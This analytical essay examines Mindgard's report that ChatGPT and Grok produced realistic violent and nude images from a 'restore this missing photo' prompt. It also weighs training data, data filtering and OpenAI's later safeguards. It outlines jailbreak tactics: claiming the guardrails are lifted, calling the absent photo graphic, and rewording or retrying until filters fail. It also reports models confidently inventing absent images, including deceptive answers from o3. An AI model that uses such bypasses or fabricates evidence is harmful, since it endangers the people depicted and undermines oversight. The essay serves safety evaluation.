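- **How much harm is done.** The sceptics see an unpleasant picture that the user could have found elsewhere. Nightingale and CARE also have in mind the real people whose images may lie behind it, or whose faces someone may add.
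- **Who should check.** The candidates are OpenAI itself, testing companies such as Mindgard and a public body such as the AI Security Institute, and they differ in how much they can see and in who pays them.

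## Whether the prompt asked for violence

Mindgard claims that ChatGPT made violent pictures "of its own volition." If so, ChatGPT should draw violent pictures reasonably often when a request contains no hint of violence. Nobody has published a test of that prediction. The evidence so far consists mostly of differing descriptions of the altered prompt.

### What the prompt contained

The BBC reported that the prompt did not specify what the picture should show, and IBTimes UK repeated this. Axios, which reviewed the prompt for its story on Grok, wrote that it never explicitly requested sexual or violent material. The BBC and Axios had both seen how the researchers worked, and their reports support Mindgard's claim that the prompt did not explicitly ask for violence, though a prompt can hint at a subject without naming it.

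Mindgard acknowledges part of the hint in its July post. In the sentence that contains "of its own volition", Mindgard also says the researchers told ChatGPT that "the guardrails had been lifted" and that it could generate pictures without restriction. Later in the post, Mindgard attributes the difference between ChatGPT's pictures and Grok's to how each model interprets "no restrictions". By that explanation, both systems were responding to a message about limits.

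Malwarebytes reports that the researchers gave a stronger hint by persuading ChatGPT that the original picture was extremely graphic, "even when it wasn't". A user who calls the missing photo graphic has more or less described what to draw, which goes beyond giving permission. The report's wording is imprecise, since there was no original picture, and the writer may have condensed several prompts into one sentence.

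Readers of Nightingale's account also disagreed in June about whether the prompt asked for violence. Some pointed out that he had described the missing picture as violent or graphic. Others replied that the first prompt included a vague apology but didn't specify any type of content, and that the stronger hints came in later variations, which he wrote to see how much worse the results could get.

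These accounts are consistent if Mindgard used a series of prompts that hinted faintly at violence at first and more plainly later. Mindgard refers to the prompt's "subsequent variations", and the BBC, Malwarebytes and the readers may each have described a different stage. Mindgard's claim is fairly strong if the realistic murder victims appeared at the first stage, but it mostly fails if they appeared only after someone had called the photo graphic. The July post doesn't show which wording produced each picture.

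### What a model does with an open request

An image model learns which pictures tend to go with which words. A request that names a subject rules out nearly all pictures of other things. When a request names no subject, many pictures remain possible, and the model generates one partly at random. Every word in the request affects which pictures are more likely, including words that don't describe a subject.

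A made-up example shows how much an apology can matter. Suppose 100,000 people want a photo restored, and 100 of them have a gruesome one. Half of those 100 apologise for the photo, while only one in 200 of the others, or about 500 people, apologises for anything. Of the roughly 550 people who apologise, 50 have a gruesome photo. An apology therefore raises the chance of a gruesome photo from 0.1% to about 9%, even though nobody has mentioned violence. A model learns similar associations from what people write and photograph, without doing this calculation.

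A mention of limits has a similar effect, because people seldom say the rules are off before asking for a harmless picture. It is less specific than calling a photo graphic, though. ChatGPT's rules also restrict nudity, so a system told only that it could break them could have drawn nudes every time. Axios reports that Grok produced both nude women and bloody body parts. The prompt probably made forbidden pictures in general more likely, and the model's own associations then determined which kind appeared. That supports a narrower version of Mindgard's claim, that the murder victim came from the system even though the user had invited something forbidden.

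ChatGPT may also have added the violence when it rewrote the user's prompt. Popular AI (2026) explains in *ChatGPT image bias* that automatic rewriting can add details to a prompt before an image tool renders anything. ChatGPT's chat model could have turned a vague hint into a description of a crime scene, which the image model then followed. The titles that ChatGPT gave the pictures are consistent with this but don't prove it. If this happened, the image model received a request for violence that the user hadn't made, and Mindgard was wrong to look for the cause only in the image model. Popular AI advises users to inspect the rewritten prompts where a tool shows them. Those prompts would be more useful evidence here than the pictures.

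### Why it invented a photo at all

The fact that the prompt left the subject open doesn't explain why ChatGPT drew anything when the sensible reply was that the photo was missing. Researchers have studied this fault mostly in vision-language models, such as ChatGPT's chat model, which take in pictures and text and answer in words.

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what a handwritten note says or what kind of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to leading models with no pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. Like a request to restore a picture, this instruction implies that there is one, even though it sounds like a call for caution.

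The cause may lie in how developers train these models. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that the training examples pair each question with the picture it is about. The examples never include a missing picture, so training never penalises a model for answering without one. They suggest that the model then behaves as if it had filled the gap with the pictures its training makes likely. In symbols,

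p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

where *a* is the answer, *q* the question, *v* a possible picture and ∅ the missing one. The last term, p̂(v | q), is how likely each picture is given the question, so the wording of the question determines what the model invents. Ahmed and colleagues assume this averaging and do not derive it. They add that people collect pictures because something in them is noteworthy, which would tilt the inventions towards the dramatic.

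A study by Asadi and colleagues offers some evidence of that tilt. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist, 200 times for each of five types. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, far more often than normal results. But the researchers had asked for a "final diagnosis", which people mostly seek when they fear that something is wrong. As with Mindgard's prompt, the question contained a hint, and the hint's effect can't be separated from the model's own tendency. Other examples from the study are less uniform. Asked to transcribe a nonexistent note, Gemini 3 Pro produced a reminder about the expiry date on some milk, while a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a despairing apology.

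OpenAI knew about the fault well before May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training in which the company removed important content from requests, such as an image the user was asking about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. OpenAI then tested its models with questions about charts that it had removed. Its older model o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the thinking version of GPT-5. A later model should have been fairly good at pointing out a missing photo, and ChatGPT did so when Android Authority's writer first tried the joke.

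The missing-photo prompt discouraged that reply. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported on 8 June that users told ChatGPT not to ask questions or request another upload. Android Authority also suspected this combination of an order to create an image and a ban on questions. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) includes a small demonstration that also restricted replies. The researchers asked several models which of four things appeared in a picture they had not supplied, and told them to answer with a single phrase. The thinking version of GPT-5 chose a person's arm. A version of Qwen, a Chinese model, named a striped wall in a colour that was not among the options. Two questions are too few to give a rate, but a model limited to a single phrase can hardly explain that the picture is missing.

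Developers can reduce this fault without knowing where the violence came from. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to refuse politely when given blank or mismatched pictures. Across 15 combinations of model and training run, the share of invented answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models also sometimes declined when the right picture was there, in 3.5% to 25% of cases across four runs of one model. If ChatGPT had reliably declined to restore a photo that nobody had attached, it would not have produced Mindgard's pictures.

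### The unaltered prompt as a comparison

Many people sent the unaltered missing-photo prompt in June without wanting to see a murder, so their results are the closest thing to a control group. *Scary ChatGPT Bug*, a blog post by Mohammadi, lists some of these results, partly from a Digital Trends article: a naked man with a fish's head in a bath, a giant rat feeding a baby, cartoon characters in violent situations and armed Teletubbies taking hostages. The post is a weak source, but the images it describes match the tone of those Android Authority saw.

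Some of those pictures are violent, so Mindgard is right that ChatGPT could produce something unpleasant without being asked. But they are also absurd, and nothing in Mohammadi's list resembles a police photograph of a body. If the list is typical, the realism and the gore came with the alteration, which matches Mindgard's own account. Changing a word or two can have a large effect if the new words suggest what the missing photo shows.

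The unaltered prompt may not have been neutral either. People mostly restore portraits, wedding photos and holiday snaps, so if a model simply filled the gap with the likeliest photo, it should have produced many ordinary family pictures. The images of fish-headed men suggest that something else influenced the results. At least one version of the prompt that readers shared in June already contained an apology, which could have been enough to steer ChatGPT towards strange images. Many people may also have received ordinary pictures and seen no reason to post them.

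That second possibility seriously weakens the comparison, because people share the pictures that frighten them. The output check distorts it in the other direction by removing some violent pictures before anyone sees them. Android Authority's trial avoids the bias from sharing, since the writer reported dull results as well as alarming ones, but it is tiny. If Gemini produced only three pictures and one was severe, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

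Mindgard has published examples of what its prompts produced, but not how many times it sent each prompt, how often ChatGPT replied that the photo was missing, or how many of the pictures were harmless.

### A test that would settle it

The missing evidence would not be hard to collect. A tester could send ChatGPT two kinds of request, each several hundred times. The neutral kind would ask it to restore a photo that was not attached, without apologizing, mentioning limits or describing the contents. The altered kind would use Mindgard's first wording. Because a word or two can matter so much, the tester should use a dozen or more neutral wordings, in case one contains an unnoticed hint.

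Each request should start a new conversation, with ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats turned off. The tester should alternate the two kinds of request, so that if OpenAI changed the system halfway through, the change would affect both equally. The tester should also count refusals and replies about a missing photo. A third group of requests, for a picture of anything with no mention of a photo, would show whether asking for a restoration makes the results darker.

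People who did not know which request had led to which picture would then grade the pictures against written definitions. Earlier research on invented images used similar methods. Asadi and colleagues repeated each medical request 200 times, and Ahmed and colleagues checked their automated judge against 420 labels from people working blind. Those people disagreed on 13 of 140 answers about blank images and on 46 of 140 about plausible but wrong ones. Graders would probably disagree at least as often about whether a frightened person in a basement counts as violence, so the definitions would have to be written before the pictures were generated.

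Suppose a tester made 200 neutral requests and none of the 200 resulting pictures was violent. If the true rate of violent pictures is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 200 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^200. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1.5%, so the tester could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1.5%. Dividing three by the number of tries gives approximately the same limit.

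The calculation requires 200 pictures, so 200 requests may not be enough. If ChatGPT answered 160 of the requests by pointing out that the photo was missing, the tester would have only 40 pictures and could conclude only that the rate per picture was below about 7%. The tester would have to continue until there were 200 pictures, which could take a while with a model that has learned to point out missing photos.

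If the altered wording then gave 30 violent pictures in 200, the true rate would probably lie between 11% and 21%. With a neutral rate below 1.5%, the hint would account for most of the violence, and the sceptics would be largely right. If the neutral wording gave ten violent pictures in 200, its rate would be roughly 3% to 9%, and Mindgard could fairly say that ChatGPT produced violence unprompted, even if the altered wording produced more. Smaller differences would need a bigger test, with nearly 800 pictures from each wording for a four-in-five chance of telling a 1% rate from a 3% rate.

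An outsider may no longer be able to run this test on the system Mindgard used, since both the image model and the safeguards have changed. A clean result today might reflect a better model or a better filter. OpenAI could still run the test on the May version if it kept a working copy of both models and the checks around them.

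## Whether the pictures reflect the training data

The altered prompt may have invited violence, but it did not describe a face, a room or a wound, so ChatGPT had to get those details elsewhere. Nightingale thinks they came from real victims. Malwarebytes quotes him as writing that the dead woman in one picture "is based on someone" or is "a compilation of images of murdered women". In the BBC article, which the Ghanaian news site Graphic Online republished, he writes more mildly that the picture "has ties to real images, and the real world".

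In the mildest sense, the pictures are almost certainly based on real people, because image models learn what people look like mainly from photographs of them. The pictures could be a compilation of murdered women only if OpenAI trained its model on photographs of such women. If "based on someone" means one particular woman, the model must have reproduced at least part of a photograph of her.

### Copying and combining

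Training an image model adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model can produce pictures that fit their captions. The model does not keep the training pictures in a file, and the numbers mostly capture patterns that many pictures share, such as how skin reflects a camera flash. But if the same picture appears often enough in the training data, the model can learn to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing training images or near-identical variants, and cites earlier work on how it varies with duplication, dataset size and model capacity.

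OpenAI measured memorisation in 2022, while preparing an image model called DALL·E 2. It took 50,000 prompts from the training data, used a model to generate a picture for each and compared the results with the originals. Only a few hundred were true copies. Nearly all of those were simple graphics, and every one had many near-duplicates in the training data. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, and repeated the test with a new model. It found no copies, even when it compared each new picture with the entire training set. The true rate for these prompts was therefore probably below 6 in 100,000, and copying was unusually likely with them because they came from the training data.

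More recent studies often use Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download and inspect. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) works with 500 memorised examples that the researcher Webster identified in 2023. Some are verbatim copies, and others are template copies, which keep part of a picture's content or layout and change the rest. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) also starts from Webster's examples and keeps 70 verbatim and 24 template cases after removing duplicates and mismatched captions. These counts don't show how often the model copies, because Webster was searching for copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* notes that verbatim copying is much rarer in newer models trained on data without duplicates, and it tests only template copying on the later Stable Diffusion 2.0.

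A template copy would fit Nightingale's claim best, because a model could keep the pose and the room from a real photograph and change the woman's face. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* reports that such partial copying is harder to detect. The most likely source would be a notorious photograph that hundreds of websites had reprinted. A police photograph that leaked once to an obscure site would be an unlikely source.

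These studies examined diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture. OpenAI described its 2025 image generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture in sequence, with each part depending on those before it. OpenAI's April 2026 card does not give the design of Images 2.0. Duplicates in the training data probably encourage memorisation in either design, since researchers have found that language models, which are usually autoregressive, also memorise duplicated text.

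Models can also combine things that never appeared together in their training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that removing abuse images from training data is not enough, because a model trained on some pictures of children and others of adult sexual content may combine the two. A model could assemble a murder scene in the same way, as the sceptics argued. Even the harsh flash and poor framing that make a picture look like police evidence are common in ordinary snapshots.

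A picture's forensic look is weak evidence that the model was trained on forensic photographs. However, a very large collection of pictures from the internet very likely contains some real crime scenes, which probably had some influence on the result. It is impossible to judge how much from the picture alone.

OpenAI could test the stronger claim by repeating its 2022 search, comparing Mindgard's uncovered originals with all of the model's training data. Outsiders could try a reverse image search, but it would miss pictures that OpenAI licensed privately or that have since gone offline. Nobody has published a matching photograph. Until somebody does, the woman is unlikely to have been a copy of one real victim, but it is quite possible that she was a mixture that included real victims.

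### The Grok comparison

Mindgard found on 11 June that the same prompt worked on Grok. In its July post, it treated the contrast between Grok's stylised pictures and ChatGPT's realistic ones as evidence about training. Mindgard likened Grok's violent pictures to adult-rated horror films such as *Event Horizon*, and its nudes to professional studio work. It found ChatGPT's sexual pictures more amateurish and degrading, and wrote that OpenAI's system "seemed to default to the darkest, most degrading realism it could muster".

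The researchers gave Axios a video showing that the jailbreak still worked on Grok the weekend before the post appeared. Grok had refused the reporters' attempts, but Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited pictures. SpaceXAI did not comment. Grok's terms of service warn that suggestive or coarse language may lead to sexual or violent responses.

Garraghan's suggestion that training data explains the difference is a reasonable guess, and the study by Creţu and colleagues gives it some support. They removed most pictures of children from a training set and then prompted the resulting model to draw children. With some prompts, its pictures were more likely than an unfiltered model's to look like paintings or dolls instead of photographs. If SpaceXAI had removed most realistic gore but kept horror films, Grok might have drawn the pictures Mindgard saw. But SpaceXAI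 may not have done this, and several other causes would produce the same pictures.

Chance is the easiest explanation to assess. Mindgard's post shows two pictures from each system and does not give the number of attempts. If both systems made realistic and stylised pictures equally often, the probability that one system's two pictures would both be realistic and the other's both stylised would be one in eight. With five pictures from each, it would be one in 512. Mindgard presumably saw many more pictures than it published, so chance alone is not a good explanation unless most of them came from a few conversations in which earlier pictures influenced the style of later ones. The researchers also knew which system had made each picture when they judged its style.

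Different checks could have produced the contrast even if the two image models were identical. For example, if both models drew realistic and stylised gore equally often, and Grok's output check blocked 95% of the realistic pictures but only half of the stylised ones, ten of every eleven pictures that reached the user would be stylised. The refusals Axios met show that something was blocking requests to Grok, but not whether it treated realistic pictures more strictly.

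This explanation works less well for ChatGPT. In its 2025 card, OpenAI wrote that it generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional contexts but aimed to prevent photorealistic graphic violence in certain contexts. If the checks applied the same policy in 2026, they should have removed realistic pictures more often than stylised ones. But ChatGPT's pictures were realistic, so either its image model strongly tended to produce realistic pictures or the checks had a weakness that had little to do with style.

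ChatGPT's lean towards realism may have nothing to do with gore. OpenAI advertised the "heightened realism" of Images 2.0, and a user who asks for a photo to be restored is practically asking for something that looks like an old snapshot. Grok may make all its pictures glossier. Mindgard could check this by sending both systems the same open-ended requests for harmless pictures. If ChatGPT's birthday parties looked like phone snapshots and Grok's looked like advertisements, the contrast between their murder scenes would be weak evidence of what violent material either company had used.

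The chat model's rewriting of prompts, discussed earlier, could also have set the style. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes tuning ChatGPT to do this, "filling in interesting details" when a request was vague. If ChatGPT still did this in 2026 and tended to write prompts like police reports, while Grok's chat model wrote them like film treatments, two image models with identical training would have produced different pictures.

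Developers can also change what a model draws after it has learned from its main collection of pictures, without having to remove any of them. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures from innocent requests, including one for a picnic in a park. OpenAI added a step that detected such a picture and steered the next attempt away from it, and the rate fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke the problem. OpenAI also credited training, not cleaner data, for thinking mode's smaller share of violating images in the April test.

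Something in each company's system clearly influenced the pictures, and training data is one of several possible explanations. But the comparison gives almost no support to the idea that ChatGPT's pictures looked like real crime scenes because it was trained on images of real victims.

### What OpenAI says about its data

In its 2022 account of DALL·E 2, OpenAI warned of something close to the Mindgard incident. It wrote that without filtering, the model might return graphic images "unintentionally in response to seemingly innocuous prompts". OpenAI therefore trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content, and set them to remove nearly all such pictures even if many acceptable ones were removed too. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on new material later, but removing what the model has already learned is much harder. In OpenAI's comparison, a filtered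 model generally produced less graphic content on request than an unfiltered one.

A year later, OpenAI relaxed this policy for DALL·E 3. It still tried to remove the most explicit sexual and violent pictures, but it wrote that it had loosened its broad filters for both kinds and relied more on narrow filters for important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The looser filters gave OpenAI more training data and reduced a bias against drawing women, because the old filters had removed pictures of women disproportionately often.

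Since then, OpenAI has published less about violence in its image models' training images. In its 2024 card for GPT-4o, OpenAI listed violence among the things it filtered from training data in general. For image-generation data, it named graphic sexual material and child sexual abuse material, but not violence. The card for Images 2.0 has no section on training data.

The September card for Images 2.5 does have a section on training data. OpenAI writes that the data includes public material from the internet, material from partner companies and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Its classifiers look for "harmful or sensitive content", and the only example it gives is sexual content involving a minor. OpenAI does not mention violence in that section, though "harmful" could easily include photographs of murder victims. It does not report how many pictures it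 removed or how many its classifiers missed. It also does not say whether it filtered the data for Images 2.0 in the same way.

On its page about child sexual exploitation, OpenAI writes that it removes abuse material from training data to keep models from developing the ability to produce it. OpenAI may apply a similar policy to gore without publishing the details, or it may have decided that gore has too many legitimate uses to remove. Mindgard's claim that OpenAI trained its model on offensive pictures is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

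### Whether cleaner data would have prevented the pictures

The study by Creţu and colleagues is a useful test of data filtering, although it concerns children and not gore. They wanted to know whether removing pictures of children from training data would stop people from using a model to make child sexual abuse material. They could not legally or ethically make such material, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, which also combines a child with something that changes the child's appearance.

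The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one used both the picture and the caption, and caught 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed people but no child. In one of the datasets they used, about 7% of pictures contained a child. At that rate, a billion pictures would include about 70 million with a child, and a detector that caught 93.9% of those would miss more than 4 million.

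The researchers then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, with and without the filter. One dataset had about 2.3 million pictures, of which an estimated 9,800 still showed children after filtering. The other had about 34 million, and the filter worked less well on it, leaving about 519,000 pictures of children. The filter discarded more than a quarter of each dataset, including many pictures without children. People recruited online judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

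Filtering made such a picture only slightly harder to get. The researchers calculated how many prompts a person would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. With ordinary prompts, the number was 12 for the filtered models on the smaller dataset and nine on the larger, so roughly a quarter of attempts succeeded. An automated search for better prompts reduced the numbers to nine and seven. However, the children looked much older, at about 15 on average instead of about 7½.

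People who can download a model can also train it further, and the researchers found that this almost completely undid the filter. Retraining undid even a perfect filter, which they simulated with a version of Stable Diffusion that was older than a particular Pokémon character and so could not have learned from pictures of it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after they trained the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses.

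ChatGPT's users can't download its image model, so the relevant results are those for prompting alone. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives such closed models limited protection. They did not test filtering together with prompt and output checks, which OpenAI also uses. Even if filtering only made violent pictures rarer, it would leave less for those checks to catch.

The study also differs from Mindgard's test in a way that could make filtering look weaker than it would be against the missing-photo prompt. The researchers asked for a child wearing glasses, while the people who shared the joke asked for nothing in particular. Suppose that 10% of the training pictures that fit a vague request are gory, and that a model produces gory pictures in the same proportion. Removing 94% of the gory training pictures would reduce their share to about 0.7%. But if the request hints so strongly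 at violence that 90% of the fitting pictures are gory, the same filter would leave the share at 35%. Real models follow such proportions only loosely, but a filter probably helps most with the pictures that nobody asked for. How much it would have helped here depends partly on what the altered prompt implied.

Pictures of gore are also much rarer than pictures of children. If one picture in 10,000 showed gore, a billion pictures would contain 100,000, and a detector as good as the best one in the study would miss about 6,000. That might or might not be enough for a model to learn to draw gore convincingly. Creţu and colleagues leave open the possibility that imperfect detection could remove enough pictures to prevent users from getting the unwanted images through prompts, and they suggest studying which of the remaining pictures contribute to the unwanted ability.

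A detector for gore would probably be less accurate than one for children. A person is either under 18 or not, even if a photograph doesn't show which. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" was too hard to define, and "extreme gore" has the same problem. Someone would have to decide whether it includes a boxer's cut eye, an operation or a zombie costume. A gore filter would also do little to prevent pictures like Mindgard's of a frightened, clothed person who had been tied up, because it could not remove every picture of a frightened face or a bare room from the training data.

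The surest way to prevent such pictures would be to remove far more from the training data. Creţu and colleagues cite GLIDE, an earlier model that its developers trained without pictures of people. The developers then could not get it to draw a person at all, a limitation few customers would want in ChatGPT.

Milder filters also have side effects. OpenAI removed about 5% of DALL·E 2's data, and most of what it removed broke no rule. The word "woman" became 14% less common in the captions, while "man" became only 6% less common. OpenAI largely closed this gap by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. When asked for a military protest, a filtered model almost never drew guns. In the study by Creţu and colleagues, one filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds.

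Removing gore from the training data would probably hurt artists most, since horror illustrators and painters of battles or crucifixions need to depict wounds. A first-aid teacher might want a realistic injury that belongs to no real patient, though the medical details would need checking in any case. News organisations would lose less, since few reputable editors would print an invented photograph of a massacre. But an archivist might use the same tool to repair a damaged war photograph, and a model trained without images of wounds could replace a wound with healthy skin without any warning.

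OpenAI's rules make exceptions for uses like these, and the company can at least try to apply them by basing its checks partly on the user's request. A training filter can't make exceptions for a particular user, because it removes the pictures before anyone makes a request.

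## Whether the new safeguards worked

By June, OpenAI had to fix a system that people were already using every day. It could add a check or adjust the chat model fairly quickly, but training a new image model on different data would take much longer. Information about what it actually did comes from one short statement, a line or two in the BBC's report, and the experience of Mindgard's researchers, who could see only the responses to their requests.

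### What OpenAI changed

Mindgard inferred the May block without access to OpenAI's systems, and such inferences are unreliable when a system answers the same prompt differently each time. If the altered prompt had previously worked in half of all tries, five failures in a row would be good evidence of a block, because they would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If it had worked in one try in five, they would happen by chance about a third of the time. Mindgard has published neither its success rate nor its number of tries. But its researchers presumably sent the prompt often enough to notice a change, and OpenAI had their report by then, so it is more likely than not that OpenAI added a block in May without announcing it.

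OpenAI announced the June safeguards, and the BBC reported that they were aimed at this type of prompt. Adepu's *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* describes OpenAI's investigation as still under way. OpenAI may have had more work to do, or the article may just have been loosely worded.

The phrase "this type of prompt" suggests that OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles requests. If the company had tightened its checks on finished images, it would more naturally have mentioned a type of image. But this is only a press statement, and its wording may repeat the journalist's description of the problem.

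The BBC said the later protections would encourage the model not to make a picture. That is close to teaching ChatGPT to ask for the missing photo, but the BBC's wording also covers refusing or answering in some other way. The difference matters because ChatGPT has to recognise a request as suspicious before it can refuse on those grounds, whereas it can ask for the photo just by noticing that none is attached.

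"Encourage" is also weaker than "block". It would fit a change to the chat model's training, or a new line in the instructions the model reads before each conversation. Either change would make a picture less likely without ruling it out.

### The retests

Small changes could still get around the safeguards in mid-June, when the BBC's article came out. But OpenAI had not finished introducing the safeguards, so this early retest may not show how well the full set works.

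Mindgard's July post could be stronger evidence, depending on when the company ran its undated follow-up test. If it ran the test in July, OpenAI's later protections failed even after several weeks in place. If the test was the same round of testing that the researchers described to the BBC, the post adds a complaint but no new result.

Mindgard's guess that OpenAI had added a simple filter is partly justified. The new safeguard probably checked the request rather than the finished picture. If it had checked the picture, rewording the request should have made little difference unless the picture changed too.

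It is harder to tell whether the safeguard was simple. A simple filter can block one wording of a request and allow a slightly different one, but so can a chat model trained to decline certain requests or a sophisticated program that judges requests against a written policy. From the outside, these failures look the same.

The retests also don't show how much the safeguards helped. Suppose that requests of this kind produced a violating image in 30 of every 100 tries before June and in 3 of every 100 afterwards. The risk from a single request would have fallen by 90%, but a tester who made 50 tries would still have a 78% chance of getting at least one violating image. Mindgard could then truthfully report that small changes still worked, even as OpenAI truthfully reported a large improvement.

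However, an average like that can make a repair look more effective than it is. People share the wordings that work, so if one variant succeeds half the time and someone posts it, the average over all the variants no longer reflects how often users' prompts succeed. Mindgard was right to look for variants as well as test the original prompt. A repair that fails on the first few variants a tester tries is much weaker than one that first fails on the five-hundredth, and Mindgard has not said how many it tried before one worked. Its July post mentions "only minor variation of the prompt", which suggests that the search was short.

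A retest is easier to interpret when the testers publish their counts, as tests of Grok show. According to Malwarebytes, reporters got sexualised pictures from 45 of 55 prompts, and from 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, even when they said that the people shown had not consented. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, which is still very high. Chance alone could produce a drop that large about one time in ten, so it is uncertain whether Grok improved. Nobody can make the same calculation for ChatGPT before and after June.

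### The nude images of January

OpenAI had already tried to fix a similar problem that year. In January, Mindgard reported a fault that let its researchers make nude images and put the faces of public figures on them. The researchers could still make such images after OpenAI said it had fixed the fault.

Accounts differ on how the researchers got past the new safeguards. Malwarebytes writes that Mindgard adjusted the same prompt, which would mean that OpenAI's fix was narrow. The BBC reported that an alternative method still worked, which could mean that OpenAI had fully blocked the first method but not another. Both may be true, since a researcher testing the fix would probably try small changes before looking for a new method. Either way, the researchers could still produce a forbidden picture in June, about 20 weeks after they had told OpenAI about the fault.

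OpenAI's ban on intimate pictures of real people made without their consent is among its clearest rules, and the broad exceptions that complicate decisions about gore hardly apply to it. These pictures should therefore have been easier for the checks to judge than a grim scene produced by a vague request to restore a photo. If OpenAI could not fully block them in 20 weeks, a few days' work on graphic crime-scene images was unlikely to block those reliably.

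This record is biased, because a security company has more reason to write about a repair that failed than about one that worked. OpenAI may have fixed dozens of reported faults that no one mentioned again. Two poor repairs show that OpenAI's assurances need checking, but not how often its repairs fail.

They also don't show that OpenAI is unusually careless. The AI Security Institute was able to jailbreak every system it tested in 2025, which suggests that safeguards across the industry can usually be bypassed. It is fairer to judge a fix by how much longer it takes to find the next bypass.

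### Four kinds of fix

Blocking specific wording is the quickest and cheapest fix, because a company can add phrases to a list, or examples to a classifier's training set, without changing the image model. This stops people who copy a prompt from social media, who were probably nearly everyone sending the joke in June, but not people willing to reword the request.

Widening the block to cover rewritten prompts also stops legitimate requests. Someone who uploads a photo of a relative's car accident and warns ChatGPT that it is upsetting may use much the same wording as a tester who has uploaded nothing. Applying the block only when no photo is attached would stop far fewer legitimate requests, and software can check for an attachment without judging the user's intentions.

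Once the system detects that the photo is missing, it can request an upload. This would have stopped both the joke and the altered prompt, since both relied on ChatGPT making up the missing photo. It would also barely inconvenience honest users, because someone who has forgotten an attachment usually wants to know. Android Authority's writer found that ChatGPT often did this already, so OpenAI mainly had to make it more consistent.

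The hard part is recognising which requests need a photo. "Restore my grandmother's portrait" needs one, "draw a faded Victorian portrait" doesn't, and "now fix the colours" may refer to a picture from ten minutes earlier. If the model asks too often, it will annoy people who have already supplied the photo, as happened with some of the models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline. Asking for missing photos also doesn't change the image model. Another open-ended request could hint at violence in the same way without mentioning a photo, and ChatGPT would have no missing file to detect.

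A stricter output check doesn't depend on the user's wording, so it is the natural defence against unforeseen prompts. How well it works depends partly on its design. *Towards Policy Adaptive Image* (2026) describes early automatic moderators that were effective for a fixed category, such as sexual imagery, but could not recognise new kinds of harm. Later systems learned to match pictures with written descriptions, so a developer can name a new kind of harm without first collecting thousands of examples. OpenAI's safety reasoning model, which applies written rules, is more capable than the early moderators, but it still let Mindgard's pictures through.

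The more pictures people make, the more lawful ones a stricter check can wrongly block. OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If a stricter check wrongly blocked one more picture in every thousand, it would block 4 million more lawful pictures a week. Inspection also takes time, and OpenAI advertises that its fastest setting can make a picture in as little as six seconds.

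Some customers already find the checks too strict. In a post called *API Issue* on OpenAI's forum for developers, who build the image model into their own products, one person complained about a prompt that always worked in ChatGPT. When they used it to request six pictures through the developers' service, with moderation set to low, the safety system rejected the request and returned none. They suspected that developers faced stricter moderation than ChatGPT's users, but said the model might also have been making bad pictures. This is only one complaint, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

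OpenAI could apply a stricter output check only when ChatGPT was about to generate a "restored" photo without having received an original. Hardly anyone needs a realistic image of a corpse in that situation, so the check could block any doubtful image without hindering horror illustrators or nurses.

The most thorough fix is to change what the image model draws, by filtering its training data or training it further. It is also the slowest, and it can remove abilities that other users need.

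A related approach is to change the request before it reaches the image model. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes how two image generators handle harmful requests. Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies a request so that it produces a safer picture. Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, either blocks a request or lets it through, and when its filters fail, the pictures tend to be highly toxic or disturbing. Mindgard would expect much the same from a filter placed over a model whose tendencies have not changed.

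*A Safety Report* found that 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe on T2ISafety, a standard set of test prompts, against 40% of Seedream's. Both models did badly on violence and disturbing content. The two companies' models differ in many other ways, so the rewriting may not explain the 12-point gap. Rewriting would probably help less with the missing-photo prompt than with an open demand for gore, because the system would first have to detect that the request could lead to a harmful image.

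OpenAI can combine these safeguards. Suppose that people send 1,000 rewordings of the altered prompt and a block on wording stops 700. ChatGPT asks for the missing photo in 270 of the remaining 300 cases and makes a picture in the other 30. If all 30 pictures are violating images and the output check catches 25, five reach the user. Together, the three safeguards in this example stop 99.5% of the requests, although none stops more than 90% of what reaches it.

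Safeguards are less likely to miss the same requests if they use different information, such as the user's words, the presence of a file and the contents of the picture. Even then, a persistent tester would eventually find one of the five.

### The September model

In September, OpenAI replaced Images 2.0 with Images 2.5, which comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The new model's card does not mention the June incident, so any link between that incident and the changes to the checks is an inference.

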